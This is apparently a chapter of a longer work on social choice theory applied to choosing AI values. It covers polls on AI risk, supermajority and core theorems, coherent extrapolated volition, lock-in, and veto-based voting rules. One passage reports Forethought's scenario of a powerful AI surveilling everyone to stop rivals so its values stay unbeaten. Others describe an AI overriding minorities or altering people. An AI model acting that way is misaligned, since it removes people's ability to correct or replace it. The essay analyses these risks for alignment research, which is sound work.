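In the amateur polls, 75 per cent opposed building superintelligence, and no positive proposal had more than 51 per cent in favour. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A University of Maryland survey in the summer of 2025 gave 1,202 American adults the strongest arguments on both sides before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Seventy-four per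 cent favoured the treaty, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, with almost no difference between the parties.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between policies with different features. Respondents in every country put safety before innovation, though more strongly in some than in others. Such experiments usually report averages, and a feature can do well on average because a minority cares about it intensely. The result therefore does not show that a majority puts safety first, let alone a supermajority.

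The questions in these polls differ, so it is hard to tell whether the danger or the wording produced the agreement. Bryson Gillette's survey is a fairer test because the same people rated benefits as reasons to develop AI and risks as reasons not to. The survey covered both expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals, and superhuman AI. The table shows the average share of people who called each item a good reason, with the range in brackets.

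| Type of AI | Benefits as reasons to develop it | Risks as reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | 68.0% (57–83%) | 61.8% (59–64%) |
| Superhuman | 59.8% (53–67%) | 64.5% (61–66%) |

The claim fails for expert-level AI, where the benefits drew more agreement on average than the risks. Curing diseases drew 83 per cent, more than any other item in either half of the survey. The claim holds for superhuman AI, where the risks drew more agreement than the benefits, but by less than five points. Only 66 per cent of respondents agreed that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, while 67 per cent agreed that the prospect of solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it.

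Hopes may look more scattered than fears partly because of how surveys collect them. Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. According to *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026), the largest group of answers, roughly a third, was about having more time, money and mental space. About a quarter concerned better work and a fifth personal growth. When each answer goes into only one category, no category is likely to reach two-thirds, even if everyone would welcome all of these benefits. Bryson Gillette's respondents could endorse every benefit listed, and clear majorities endorsed most of them.

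People can also agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to choose. A vote to rule out one future concerns only that future, whereas a supermajority winner has to beat every rival. If twelve equal blocs each favored a different one of Tegmark's scenarios, they could all vote against extinction, but each scenario would still get only a twelfth of the first choices.

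## The argument that no AI values could hold a supermajority, premise by premise

If people agree on which futures to avoid but not on which to choose, a sceptic may conclude that no set of AI values could ever have a collective mandate. The full argument has three premises:

1. A mandate must hold against every feasible alternative.
2. A very powerful AI makes a vast and finely divisible range of outcomes feasible.
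3. People's preferences over that range conflict.

The sceptic concludes that no outcome is a supermajority winner and that, unless the threshold is close to unanimity, the core may be empty. These two claims rest on different mathematics:

| Result | Where it applies | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ideal point | Smooth, strictly concave preferences and room to move in every direction | No supermajority winner, unless at least 2q − n voters have exactly the same favourite |
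| Nakamura's theorem | Finite lists at least as long as the Nakamura number | Some profile has an empty core |
| Greenberg's theorem | Thresholds of d/(d + 1) or lower in d dimensions | Some profile has an empty core |
| Schofield's theorem | Simple majority rule in two or more dimensions (three if the number of voters is even) | Almost every profile has an empty core |
| Dividing a fixed stock | Purely selfish voters and any threshold short of unanimity | The core is empty |

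The claim about supermajority winners comes close to describing the real world. For there to be a winner at a two-thirds threshold, a third of the electorate, or about 2.7 billion of eight billion people, would need to have exactly the same ideal point.

The claim about the core is much weaker, and people often misread "may be empty" as "is empty". Nakamura and Greenberg proved that some possible electorate has no stable outcome, but this does not show that the actual electorate has none. If opinion is spread without gaps, a threshold of 64 per cent protects the average view in any number of dimensions. Schofield's theorem justifies "is" only under simple majority rule, and the result about dividing a stock justifies it only for purely selfish voters.

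Decades ago, Grofman and Uhlaner pointed out in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability* that majority cycles should be common according to theory, yet observers almost never find them.

### Must a mandate beat every alternative?

In the first premise, "hold against" can mean "beat" or "not lose to". If a mandate must beat every alternative, the conclusion follows almost at once, but probably no government or constitution has ever met that standard. If a mandate only has to avoid losing, the premise is far more plausible, but it implies only that the core may be empty. The argument looks conclusive only if we accept the premise in its weak sense and then draw the conclusion that needs the strong one.

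Even requiring that an AI's values never lose to an alternative may be too strict. A patient who agrees to an operation compares it with going untreated, and perhaps with one or two other treatments, but not with every operation a surgeon could perform. By the same reasoning, an AI's values would need only to beat the status quo. Ingham (2013) gives a related reason to doubt the stricter standard. Many people think a democratic government should respect the wishes of majorities, but social choice theory suggests that this demand is sometimes incoherent. When 90 voters form a cycle among A, B and C, every possible choice goes against the wishes of 60 of them, so the standard cannot separate legitimate choices from illegitimate ones.

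However, comparing a proposal with the status quo works in ordinary politics partly because people can compare it with other proposals later. A country that adopts a constitution because it beats having none can still amend it. But people who accept an AI with values A because it beats having no AI may never get to choose between values A and values B.

The comparison is also too easy to pass when the status quo is terrible, as it was when all 90 voters ranked S last. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) considers being in a 5 per cent minority whose philosophy the proposed AI overrides, and answers, "Better than being dead." A developer who persuaded the public that a rival was about to destroy the world could therefore win nearly unanimous consent for values that hardly anyone would have picked.

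If nobody can reverse a choice of AI values, it should have to do more than beat the status quo, but probably no choice could beat every alternative. A reasonable test in between is that no known alternative would win a supermajority against it. The sceptic has not shown that every choice would fail this test.

### Can the options be limited?

The second premise is hard to dispute as a claim about technology. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will aim at a good future, describes people who are millions or billions of times richer than people today. Some stay human, some enhance their bodies, and others upload their minds and modify themselves into a million different forms. Groups may also want different star systems, or want the same ones at different times. Nearly all of these differences can vary by degrees.

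But a vote could offer just a few sets of general rules, rather than every feasible option, and leave people to shape their own lives within them. Yudkowsky similarly favours a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand over an AI that optimises every detail of individual lives. With only three sets of rules on the ballot, any threshold above two-thirds guarantees that at least one is unbeaten.

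But people will judge rules by the outcomes they expect. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, even create innocent beings and torture them. The rule takes nothing from the voters, so it passes if only 20 per cent of them care about fairness. A general rule can look like a neutral framework and still decide what happens to a great many beings. A rule about who owns which resources would divide voters just as a direct vote on the shares would.

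A more promising limit excludes only rivals that are almost identical to one another. Voters then don't need to share exactly the same ideal point, and nobody has to decide which kinds of future to leave off the ballot, but a supermajority must still want roughly the same thing.

An AI could also limit the options after its launch. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could cheaply watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. If an AI did this, its values would be unbeaten because no alternative was still feasible. A test of public endorsement should compare the AI's values with the alternatives that were feasible before its launch, or an AI could pass by suppressing its competitors.

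### Would reflection bring people together?

Surveys record what people think now, often about questions they have never considered. People might agree far more if they knew the facts and had time to think. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI predict what people would want under those conditions and act on the wishes they would share.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The AI would make the same kind of correction on a much larger scale. It would model what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up with others. It would also estimate how unpredictable each of these wishes is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to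 the person as they are today.

The AI would then look for coherence, which is strong and clear agreement among many people without strong opposition. Coherent extrapolated volition could therefore reject an outcome that would win a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky's original rule also required more agreement for more specific goals. The AI would need little consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one, and the narrower the range, the more it would need. Nakamura's theorem leads to a similar pattern for a different reason. Dividing the same possibilities into narrower kinds of future makes the list longer, which raises the safe threshold.

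Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky withdrew this rule from the AI's starting design because it made large departures from the programmers' first version too hard, by requiring unrealistic unanimity. High thresholds commonly have this drawback, since they protect whatever is already in place. Yudkowsky preferred to let a sufficiently strong win replace the whole starting procedure without any compromise. One passage says that a confident prediction of 78 to 82 per cent agreement might be enough. As an ordinary voting threshold, 80 per cent guarantees an unbeaten outcome only when there are at most four options.

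The proposal does not assume that people's wishes will converge. An entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of humanity's wishes and otherwise keep acceptable options open. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. So even a complete failure to converge need not cause a disaster, but the AI might then do very little. Yudkowsky offers hardly any evidence that wishes would converge, and calls the intuition that most people want to become better "worthless reasoning".

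Forethought argues that we should not expect people to keep agreeing about what is good. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who wants the most pleasant experiences possible and someone who wants their preferences satisfied both welcome a cure for malaria, but with enough technology they would design very different lives.

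Social pressure also makes people look more alike than they are. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also reflected very little so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who start from the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but could be almost anywhere after a hundred miles.

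Forethought accepts that AI advisers could help resolve some disputes by correcting many factual and logical errors. The disagreement that remains depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may strike most people as alien, and people may learn them without wanting to act on them. If there are none, little ensures that different people will reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which kinds of minds and experiences contain the most of it, and each might regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless.

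Forethought's standard for convergence is stricter than a vote's in two ways. It requires most people with power to come to hold the correct moral view, but people who converged on a mistaken view could still produce a supermajority winner. It also takes into account how much value each side thinks it would lose, while a vote depends only on how people rank the options. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want to maximise happiness but favour different kinds of minds, and the other 30 want an untouched universe. If all 70 prefer another version of happiness to none at all, any of their futures beats the untouched universe by 70 votes to 30. The vote might still not settle which kind of happiness to create.

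Divergence may also leave a stable outcome. Forethought illustrates reflection with a set of random walks from a shared starting point. If each step is as likely to go one way as the opposite way, the walkers end up spread symmetrically around that point, and any flat cut through it leaves about half of them on each side. If voters are Euclidean and greatly outnumber the dimensions, no rival to the starting point can attract much more than half the votes, however far apart people have drifted. Reflection of this kind would therefore make a supermajority winner less likely without emptying the core.

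Reflection could threaten the core if it sorts people into blocs. Forethought expects many people to accept only reflection that cannot overturn a favourite starting belief, such as a religion or environmentalism. Their views might become more detailed and consistent without moving closer to anyone else's, and each group could end up as a separate cluster.

Agreement within a small group would be weak evidence that humanity would converge. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that powerholders reflect better when equals challenge them, because a lone ruler may hear only from flatterers. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. A few like-minded developers might therefore reflect for years, agree completely, and still be wrong about what everyone else would conclude.

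Even if the predicted wishes of all humanity did converge, real people might reject the result. Forethought suspects that many would regard their idealised selves as alien and see no reason to obey them. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that and not claim to be following the friend's deeper wishes. He applies a different rule to an extremely powerful AI, but also says that its predictions would have no moral authority, and hopes that people will eventually be wise enough to vote directly. Until they do, agreement among predicted selves is only a prediction that living people would endorse the result, and a supermajority of them could vote against it.

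### Instability gives losers another chance

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, challenged the sceptic's assumption that an empty core is bad news. Pluralists are political theorists who think democracy is safest when many groups compete and none always wins. Miller pointed out that the preference patterns they believe stabilise a democracy are essentially the ones social choice theorists regard as unstable.

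*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) proves that if majority preferences contain a cycle, there is no permanent loser, meaning a voter who is on the losing side of every majority decision. If there were one, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of theirs, so it could not contain a cycle. The proof is for simple majority rule, but the same reasoning works at any threshold, because a voter who opposed every step of a cycle would have to rank its outcomes in a circle.

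Two electorates each have 90 people and a threshold of 60. In the first, 60 people share a single ranking of the outcomes and the other 30 hold the exact reverse, so the larger group's favourite is a supermajority winner and the 30 lose every vote. The second has the familiar cycle among A, B and C. If each outcome lasts ten years before the next replaces it, every bloc gets its first, second and last choices for ten years each.

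Losers can be protected even without cycles. Miller gives an example with three voters and four options in which majority preference has no cycles, yet every voter wins some contests and loses others. Rotation also doesn't always help people. In the triangle with three voters, a series of majority votes left all of them worse off than at the start. And after some decisions, such as one that leads to extinction, nobody is left to vote again.

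Permanent AI values would also remove the next vote. Forethought defines *lock-in* as an event that greatly narrows the likely outcomes for some important feature of the long-term future. An AI-based institution could store its values in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. For a hard decision, it could restart an AI in its original state and ask for a judgment. It could also have many slightly different AIs vote, so that random changes in their values cancelled out. If people no longer died of old age, the replacement of one generation by the next would stop changing opinion too.

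Voters may choose lock-in themselves. Suppose A is in force, and everyone values their first choice at 10, their second at 6 and their last at 0. Equal rotation gives each person an average of about 5.3. If somebody proposes to make A permanent, the 30 people who rank A first vote yes. So do the 30 who rank C first, A second and B last, because a permanent 6 is better than an average of 5.3. The proposal passes with 60 votes, and the 30 people who rank A last have to live with it permanently. If B or C had been in force, voters would have made that outcome permanent for the same reason, so which outcome becomes permanent depends on when the technology for lock-in arrives.

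Miller remarks that voters whose favourite is the final choice care little about losing a few earlier contests. Under lock-in, people who lose the last vote likewise take no comfort in earlier wins.

A society could instead lock in a procedure. Forethought's examples include an institution that ensures future decisions are made democratically. Its values could depend on certain people's choices while resisting every other source of change. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly recommends preventing AI from destroying the world, then leaving how to shape the universe to a process that allows for moral growth. To survive, such a process would have to forbid votes like the one that made A permanent, even when 60 of 90 people want to hold one.

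### A stable outcome can be terrible for some people

A supermajority winner would end the instability, but it could still be a disaster for the people who voted against it. Cederborg, a critic of proposals to give an AI the goals of a group, illustrates this with a narrow majority. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything, including a mild preference for making the other 49 per cent suffer as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote, so an AI that always picks the Condorcet winner must bring it about. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that barely cares about such a policy, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

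A higher threshold protects more people if the status quo is harmless. At two-thirds, the 49 per cent could block the change, but a united 67 per cent could still impose one on the other 33. In another of Cederborg's examples, everyone except Dave wants him to stop being the kind of person who cracks his knuckles, and any threshold short of unanimity would let the AI alter his personality to make that happen.

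Bargaining can be worse than voting, because people can gain bargaining power by wanting to do serious harm. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate knowing that if they don't agree, a random draw will decide whose wishes prevail. Suppose there are 100 people, and one of them wants the other 99 tormented. Each of the 99 values having no AI at 0, a future chosen by any of the 99 at 1, and torment at −1,000. The draw is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to each of them, so they would all be better off with a guaranteed outcome worth −9, even though that is much worse than having no AI. If the torment were ten times as bad, they would accept any outcome better than −99.01.

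One repair would allow only outcomes that leave nobody worse off, by their own standards, than they would be without the AI. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes fanatics who think it deeply unethical for an AI to let heretics go unpunished, and who don't want an unethical AI to decide the fate of the world. If even one of them would prefer no AI to a merciful one, and one heretic objects to punishment, no AI is acceptable to both. Reflection might change nearly all such fanatics, but if each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of being such a fanatic after reflection, we should expect about eight, and the chance of having none would be about 0.03 per cent.

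This objection rules out requiring unanimity, but not requiring 99 per cent agreement, which eight fanatics could not block. However, a rule that only counts votes gives the same weight to a fanatic who objects to mercy as to a heretic who objects to torture, so a threshold low enough to overrule eight fanatics would also let eight victims be overruled.

Cederborg concludes that people need influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* treats this influence as necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Cederborg also argues that an AI that does what a group wants could not give people this influence, because it would have to alter Dave. This argument depends on stipulating that nobody in the group cares about individual autonomy. A real population might vote for a rule that protected Dave, but this is not guaranteed.

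Yudkowsky acknowledges the danger that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20. But he refuses to write a list of rights into the starting design, because the programmers would get some of them wrong and would be imposing their own morality on everybody. A collective procedure can later hand decisions to individuals, whereas a design that starts with separate individual choices has no way to revise the rules between individuals. As a safeguard, he proposes a *Last Judge*, a person who reviews the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the launch. Such a judge could prevent a catastrophe, but the minority would have to rely on one person's conscience.

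Individual control is also hard to define when people's interests overlap. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to grow into an adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's own wishes might keep it from growing up. When people divide a fixed stock, anyone who wants a larger share also wants somebody else to have less. If everyone could reject other people's wishes for them to have less, the existing division would stand, as it does under unanimity.

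## Voting rules that give an answer when no outcome is stable

The electorate may have to choose an outcome even when the core is empty, meaning that no outcome is stable. Minmax voting picks the outcome whose worst defeat is smallest, while a maximal lottery draws an outcome at random. The proportional veto core lets each group rule out a share of the options in proportion to its size, and collective consent is based on which outcomes people would accept.

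The cycle among A, B and C, with 30 voters in each bloc, is a hard test for any of these methods because the three outcomes are in identical positions. A rule that treats all voters equally and all outcomes equally must give all three the same result. Moving one voter from the bloc that ranks C first to the bloc that ranks A first breaks the symmetry. In this uneven cycle, A beats B by 60 votes to 30, B beats C by 61 to 29, and C beats A by 59 to 31.

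### Minmax: the smallest worst defeat

For each outcome, minmax voting finds the rival that the most voters prefer to it and counts those voters. The outcome with the lowest count wins. In the original cycle the count is 60 for every outcome, so all three tie. In the uneven cycle it is 59 for A, 60 for B and 61 for C, so A wins, although 59 of the 90 voters prefer C to A.

*On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015) gives an equivalent description in terms of thresholds. The threshold starts so high that no outcome can lose, and is then lowered one vote at a time. The outcomes that stay in the core longest are the minmax winners. In the uneven cycle, A is the only outcome left at a threshold of 60.

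The theorems about safe thresholds therefore also limit how badly a minmax winner can lose. With m outcomes, no more than (m − 1)/m of the voters can prefer any one rival to it. For three outcomes the limit is two-thirds, so the original cycle is the worst possible case. In d dimensions, under Greenberg's conditions, the limit is d/(d + 1), and it falls to 64 per cent if opinion is spread without gaps. For Euclidean voters, the minmax outcome is the point with the greatest halfspace depth. *A dynamical model of political equilibrium* (Kramer, 1977) shows that if parties keep proposing whatever wins the most votes against their opponent's latest platform, their proposals converge on the minmax outcomes.

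Minmax can also pick the outcome that most people like least. Suppose the original cycle has a fourth outcome, H, which about half of each bloc, 44 voters in all, rank first and the other 46 rank last. H loses to each of the others by 46 votes to 44, but A, B and C each still lose to one of the others by 60 to 30, so minmax picks H. At any threshold from 47 to 60, H is also the only member of the core, so even the only stable outcome can be a majority's last choice.

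A would have won if it had been H's only rival, but H wins once B and C join the ballot. Voting theorists call A, B and C *clones* because every voter ranks them next to one another. Minmax can choose an outcome that loses every contest, and adding clones can change the winner. *Split Cycle* (2020) lists both among the rule's known weaknesses. A developer who wanted H could therefore help H win by proposing several variants of A that divide A's supporters.

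With only three outcomes, the choice of method matters less. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) derives minmax, except for how it handles ties, from a short list of axioms. Five other, more elaborate methods either agree with minmax on three outcomes or differ only by narrowing down its ties.

The size of the minmax winner's worst defeat is more informative than which outcome wins. If nobody is indifferent and no rival gets more than 30 of the 90 votes against it, the outcome is a supermajority winner at a threshold of 60. If its strongest rival gets 60 votes, minmax has only found the outcome with the least opposition.

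### Maximal lotteries: an even bet against every alternative

A random draw could also settle a tie among A, B and C. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities for this draw using the margin between each pair of outcomes, meaning the number of voters who prefer the first outcome minus the number who prefer the second. If one outcome is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, the first outcome's margin over the second is, on average, zero or more.

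Halpern and colleagues explain why such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each name an outcome and one pays the other the margin between the two outcomes, both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that there is a random strategy that does not lose on average.

For the original cycle, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Against A, for instance, the lottery ties when it picks A, loses by 30 votes when it picks B, and wins by 30 votes when it picks C. In the uneven cycle, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 35.6 per cent, C 33.3 per cent and B 31.1 per cent. Adding H to the original cycle doesn't change the lottery, because H gets a probability of zero.

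However, if one outcome beats every other by simple majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. For example, an outcome with 44 supporters has no chance against one with 46.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a replacement for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on annotators' choices. In its first example, five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. A majority ranks blue first, but red has the highest Borda score, which counts how many times a person ranks one colour above another. Red scores seven, blue six and green two.

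To test the proposal, they trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons per population. One copy learned from a conventional reward model, and another by a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery. The table shows which colour each model named when asked for its favourite.

| Simulated population | Conventional training | Training towards a maximal lottery |
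|---|---|---|
| Two red–green–blue, three blue–red–green | Red | Blue |
| The same people without green | Blue | Blue |
| A three-way cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

Removing green, which nobody ranked first, reversed the conventional model's answer. The lottery-based model kept its answer and also reproduced the even split in the cycle. The experiment used one-word answers to a single question, so it shows that training can reach the right probabilities in a simple case, but not that it would for a whole set of values.

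Halpern and colleagues describe a general version of this training, called Nash learning from human feedback, and analyze how well it serves people. Annotators' choices reveal which answer they prefer but not how much they care, so any method can miss the answer with the highest average satisfaction. Suppose η measures how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. For large η, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller gap. Conventional training without the usual penalty for departing from the original model can do about twice as badly or worse. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer does no harm to a maximal lottery, but adding an almost identical answer can change the probabilities.

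A chatbot makes a new draw in every conversation, so each bloc gets its preferred answer in about a third of conversations. A draw that fixed the aims of a superintelligence would happen only once. With a threshold of 60, voters in the original cycle could immediately replace the result, so the draw settles the matter only if people commit to it beforehand.

Whether they would commit depends on how much they value their second choice. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 10 and their last at 0. If the second choice is worth 4, the lottery is worth 4.7 on average, so the 30 people who rank A second and the 30 who rank it last prefer the lottery to having A for certain. The same holds for B and C, so before the draw the lottery beats each of the three by 60 votes to 30 and is a supermajority winner on a ballot of those four options. If the second choice is worth 6, as in the earlier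 example of lock-in, each certain outcome beats the lottery by 60 to 30.

A maximal lottery uses only rankings, so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. A separate vote on whether to hold the draw could distinguish them. If sixty people vote for the draw, the procedure has a real mandate, but many of them will dislike the values it selects.

### The proportional veto core

Minmax and maximal lotteries both rely on majorities, so a minority may have no influence on the result. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the *proportional veto core*, which lets every group block a share of the outcomes in proportion to its size. A group T can block an outcome a if the outcomes that all its members prefer to a make up more than 1 − |T|/n of the total, where n is the number of voters. For example, 30 per cent of the voters can block an outcome if they agree that more than 70 per cent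 of the outcomes are better. The proportional veto core contains every outcome that no group can block.

For 100 voters and ten options, the condition gives these requirements:

| Number of options the group agrees are better | Voters needed to block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 5 | 51 |
| 8 | 21 |
| 9 | 11 |

Ninety-one votes is also the lowest safe threshold for ten options, so every outcome in the proportional veto core is in the ordinary core at that threshold. Under the proportional veto core, smaller groups can also remove outcomes they rank near the bottom.

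In the original cycle, no group can block any option. The 30 voters who rank A last agree that two-thirds of the options are better, but a group that size needs to agree on more than two-thirds. In the uneven cycle, 31 voters rank C last, and the one extra voter lets them block it, leaving only A and B. When H joins the original cycle, any 23 of the 46 voters who rank H last can block it.

Some outcome always survives if the list of outcomes is finite. Suppose the outcomes have equal weights that add up to 1, and the n voters take turns. Each voter erases slightly less than 1/n of the total weight, starting with the remaining outcome they like least. Together they erase less than 1, so some weight is left and at least one outcome survives.

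Now suppose a group T could block a. Since a kept some weight throughout, no member of T ever erased an outcome they preferred to a. Together they erased almost |T|/n of the total weight, none of it from the outcomes they all prefer to a. But those outcomes have more than 1 − |T|/n of the weight, so if each voter's share is close enough to 1/n, the two amounts add up to more than 1. That is impossible, so no group can block a. In the original cycle, each bloc erases nearly all the weight of its last choice, which leaves a little weight on each of A, B and C.

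A 99 per cent threshold would overrule any group of eight people, whether they were fanatics or victims. A proportional veto would let any eight of the world's eight billion people rule out just under a billionth of the list of possible futures. That is too little for the fanatics to block every merciful future, or for the victims to block every cruel one. If a tenth of the population would be tormented in half the futures on the list, they could be sure of removing only about a tenth of the list.

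The power of a veto thus depends on what else is on the list, which matters even more when the supply of options is unlimited. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study a group that wants to agree on a statement chosen from all the texts a language model might write. They weight each statement by the probability that a chosen generator produces it. If a model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time, a small minority can block the insult. A method that ignores clones would treat 99 interchangeable summaries as one option, so a slight majority could choose the insult instead.

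The generator can also distort the result. Chooi and colleagues give the example of 100 voters who must choose a number from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine care only about getting exactly 0, and one cares only about getting exactly 1. If the generator spreads its probability evenly over the interval, both numbers have zero probability, and the vetoes could remove both. A better generator would put more weight on options that voters value. Chooi and colleagues say voters need to find the distribution broadly acceptable, so voters would have to agree on how to generate the options before voting on them.

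### Finding a survivor among unlimited options

With infinitely many options, voters may be able to veto every one. Suppose statement 1 has a probability of one-half, statement 2 a quarter, statement 3 an eighth, and so on, and every voter prefers higher-numbered statements. Then the whole electorate can block each statement in favour of the next. Chooi and colleagues avoid this by making blocking slightly harder. To block a statement, a group T of the n voters must agree that more than 1 − |T|/n + ε of the probability is on better statements, for some small ε. With ε at 10 per cent, a group of 30 per cent of the voters must agree that better statements have more than 80 per cent of the probability, instead of more than 70 per cent.

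Under this weaker veto, each of the n voters can erase at most (1 − ε)/n of the total probability, so the surviving statements always have a combined probability of at least ε. If ε is 10 per cent, 47 statements drawn at random have at least a 99 per cent chance of including a survivor.

Identifying the survivor is harder. The algorithm draws a large batch of statements, then repeatedly asks a random voter which remaining statement they like least and removes it, until one is left. For an ε of 10 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 12,000 statements and almost as many answers. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population. But to give one answer, a voter may have to find the worst of thousands of statements. If voters can only compare two at a time, the procedure takes about 74 million comparisons.

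Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of statements, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Suppose voters are split evenly between two statements, and the generator produces one of them slightly more often. Only the more frequent statement is safe from a veto. Identifying it is like finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes a number of tosses that grows with 1/ε². The number of questions put to voters must grow the same way if the electorate, instead of the generator, leans slightly one way. For a fixed list, the number of pairwise comparisons must also grow in proportion to the number of voters times the number of options.

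Chooi and colleagues then tested much smaller samples, using simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote a statement from the viewpoint of each of 100 fictional Americans and ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The table shows the smallest ε for which the winning statement survives the vetoes of all 100 people, so lower is better.

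| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks from the sample's veto core | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Borda count | 0.75% | 0.26% |
| Schulze, a Condorcet method | 1.08% | 0.47% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.03% | 1.28% |
| Most first choices | 8.65% | 3.37% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 1.80% |

On all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than choosing at random. The five voting rules ranked in the same order on existing preference data, so the pattern does not come only from the simulation.

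The experiment also had the language model write its own compromise. Told only that the topic was abortion, the model scored 1.03 per cent with the mixed population, where lower is better. When all the voters were conservative, it scored 27.75 per cent, worse than the 17.51 per cent for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters reduced its score to 10.65 per cent, while the veto-based rule, which used rankings, scored 0.13 per cent. A system that predicted humanity's common ground without asking people could fail in the same way if it was wrong about the population.

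An outcome can survive every veto even if nobody approves of it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose 90 voters rank 91 outcomes. Each voter has a different last choice, but all rank outcome J second to last. Each voter approves of everything except J and their last choice. Any single voter can block their last choice, because they prefer 90 of the 91 outcomes to it. The vetoes therefore remove the 90 outcomes with 89 approvals each and leave only J, which has none.

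### Consent to several outcomes, or to none

Dong and colleagues address this problem by asking voters which outcomes they accept as well as how they rank them. Their method then gives *collective consent* to a set of outcomes, which may contain all of them, some or none. Most voting rules, by contrast, must pick a winner even if every option is unacceptable. If several outcomes receive consent, a later decision determines which one takes effect.

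An outcome may fail because too few people approve of it, because it is too harmful to a minority, or because something clearly better is available. The simplest test accepts every outcome that enough voters approve of, such as half or two-thirds. It judges each outcome separately, so it cannot produce a cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that any test that judges outcomes separately, treats all voters alike, treats equally ranked outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining an approval must either work this way or reject everything. But counting approvals doesn't show whether the objections are mild and scattered or come from a united minority that ranks the outcome last.

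The *Disapproval Veto Core* protects such a minority with Moulin's blocking condition, but only people who disapprove of an outcome can join a group that blocks it. Dong and colleagues show that any rule that gives minorities the same basic protection, and meets a few conditions on how groups justify their vetoes, must reject every outcome this rule rejects. However, the Disapproval Veto Core requires no minimum approval and would still accept J.

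The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* makes unpopular outcomes easier to block by comparing the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the outcome, instead of with the whole electorate. Every accepted outcome then has the approval of at least half the voters. Small groups gain only a little power from the change, and larger minorities gain more. In an electorate of 90, the share of options that 9 voters can rule out rises from 10 per cent under the Disapproval Veto Core to 11 per cent, while the share that 30 voters can rule out rises from a third to a half.

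The *disapproval Smith set* is a voting rule that compares outcomes in pairs. A voter counts in favour of x over y if they approve of x but not y, or if they disapprove of both but prefer x. An outcome is in the set if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other outcome. If any outcomes have everyone's approval, the set contains exactly those outcomes.

In the original cycle, the results depend on how many outcomes each voter approves:

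| Test | Each voter approves only their first choice | Each voter approves their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by at least half | None | A, B and C |
| Disapproval Veto Core | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | None | None |
| Disapproval Smith set | A, B and C | A, B and C |

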